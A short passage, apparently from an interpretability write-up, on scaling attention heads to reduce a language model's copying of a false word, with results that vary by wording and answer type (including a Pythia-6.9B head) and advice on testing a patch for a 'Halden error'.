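The unchanged model repeated the false word least when the wordings differed, as expected if it was matching phrases. Changing the heads helped in every row, but multiplying by ten worked better when the wordings matched, and multiplying by five worked better when they didn't. Testing only the direct wording would have led to a setting that is too strong for mixed wordings.

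A head's effect can also depend on the kind of answer. In Pythia-6.9B, one head favoured the copied word when the answer was a place and the true word when it was a language. Its average effect over the dataset was close to zero, so a search over mixed questions would have missed it. For the Halden error, the investigator should choose the heads using questions about founders, then repeat the patch with other names, sentence templates and relations, such as who designed or who directs the observatory.
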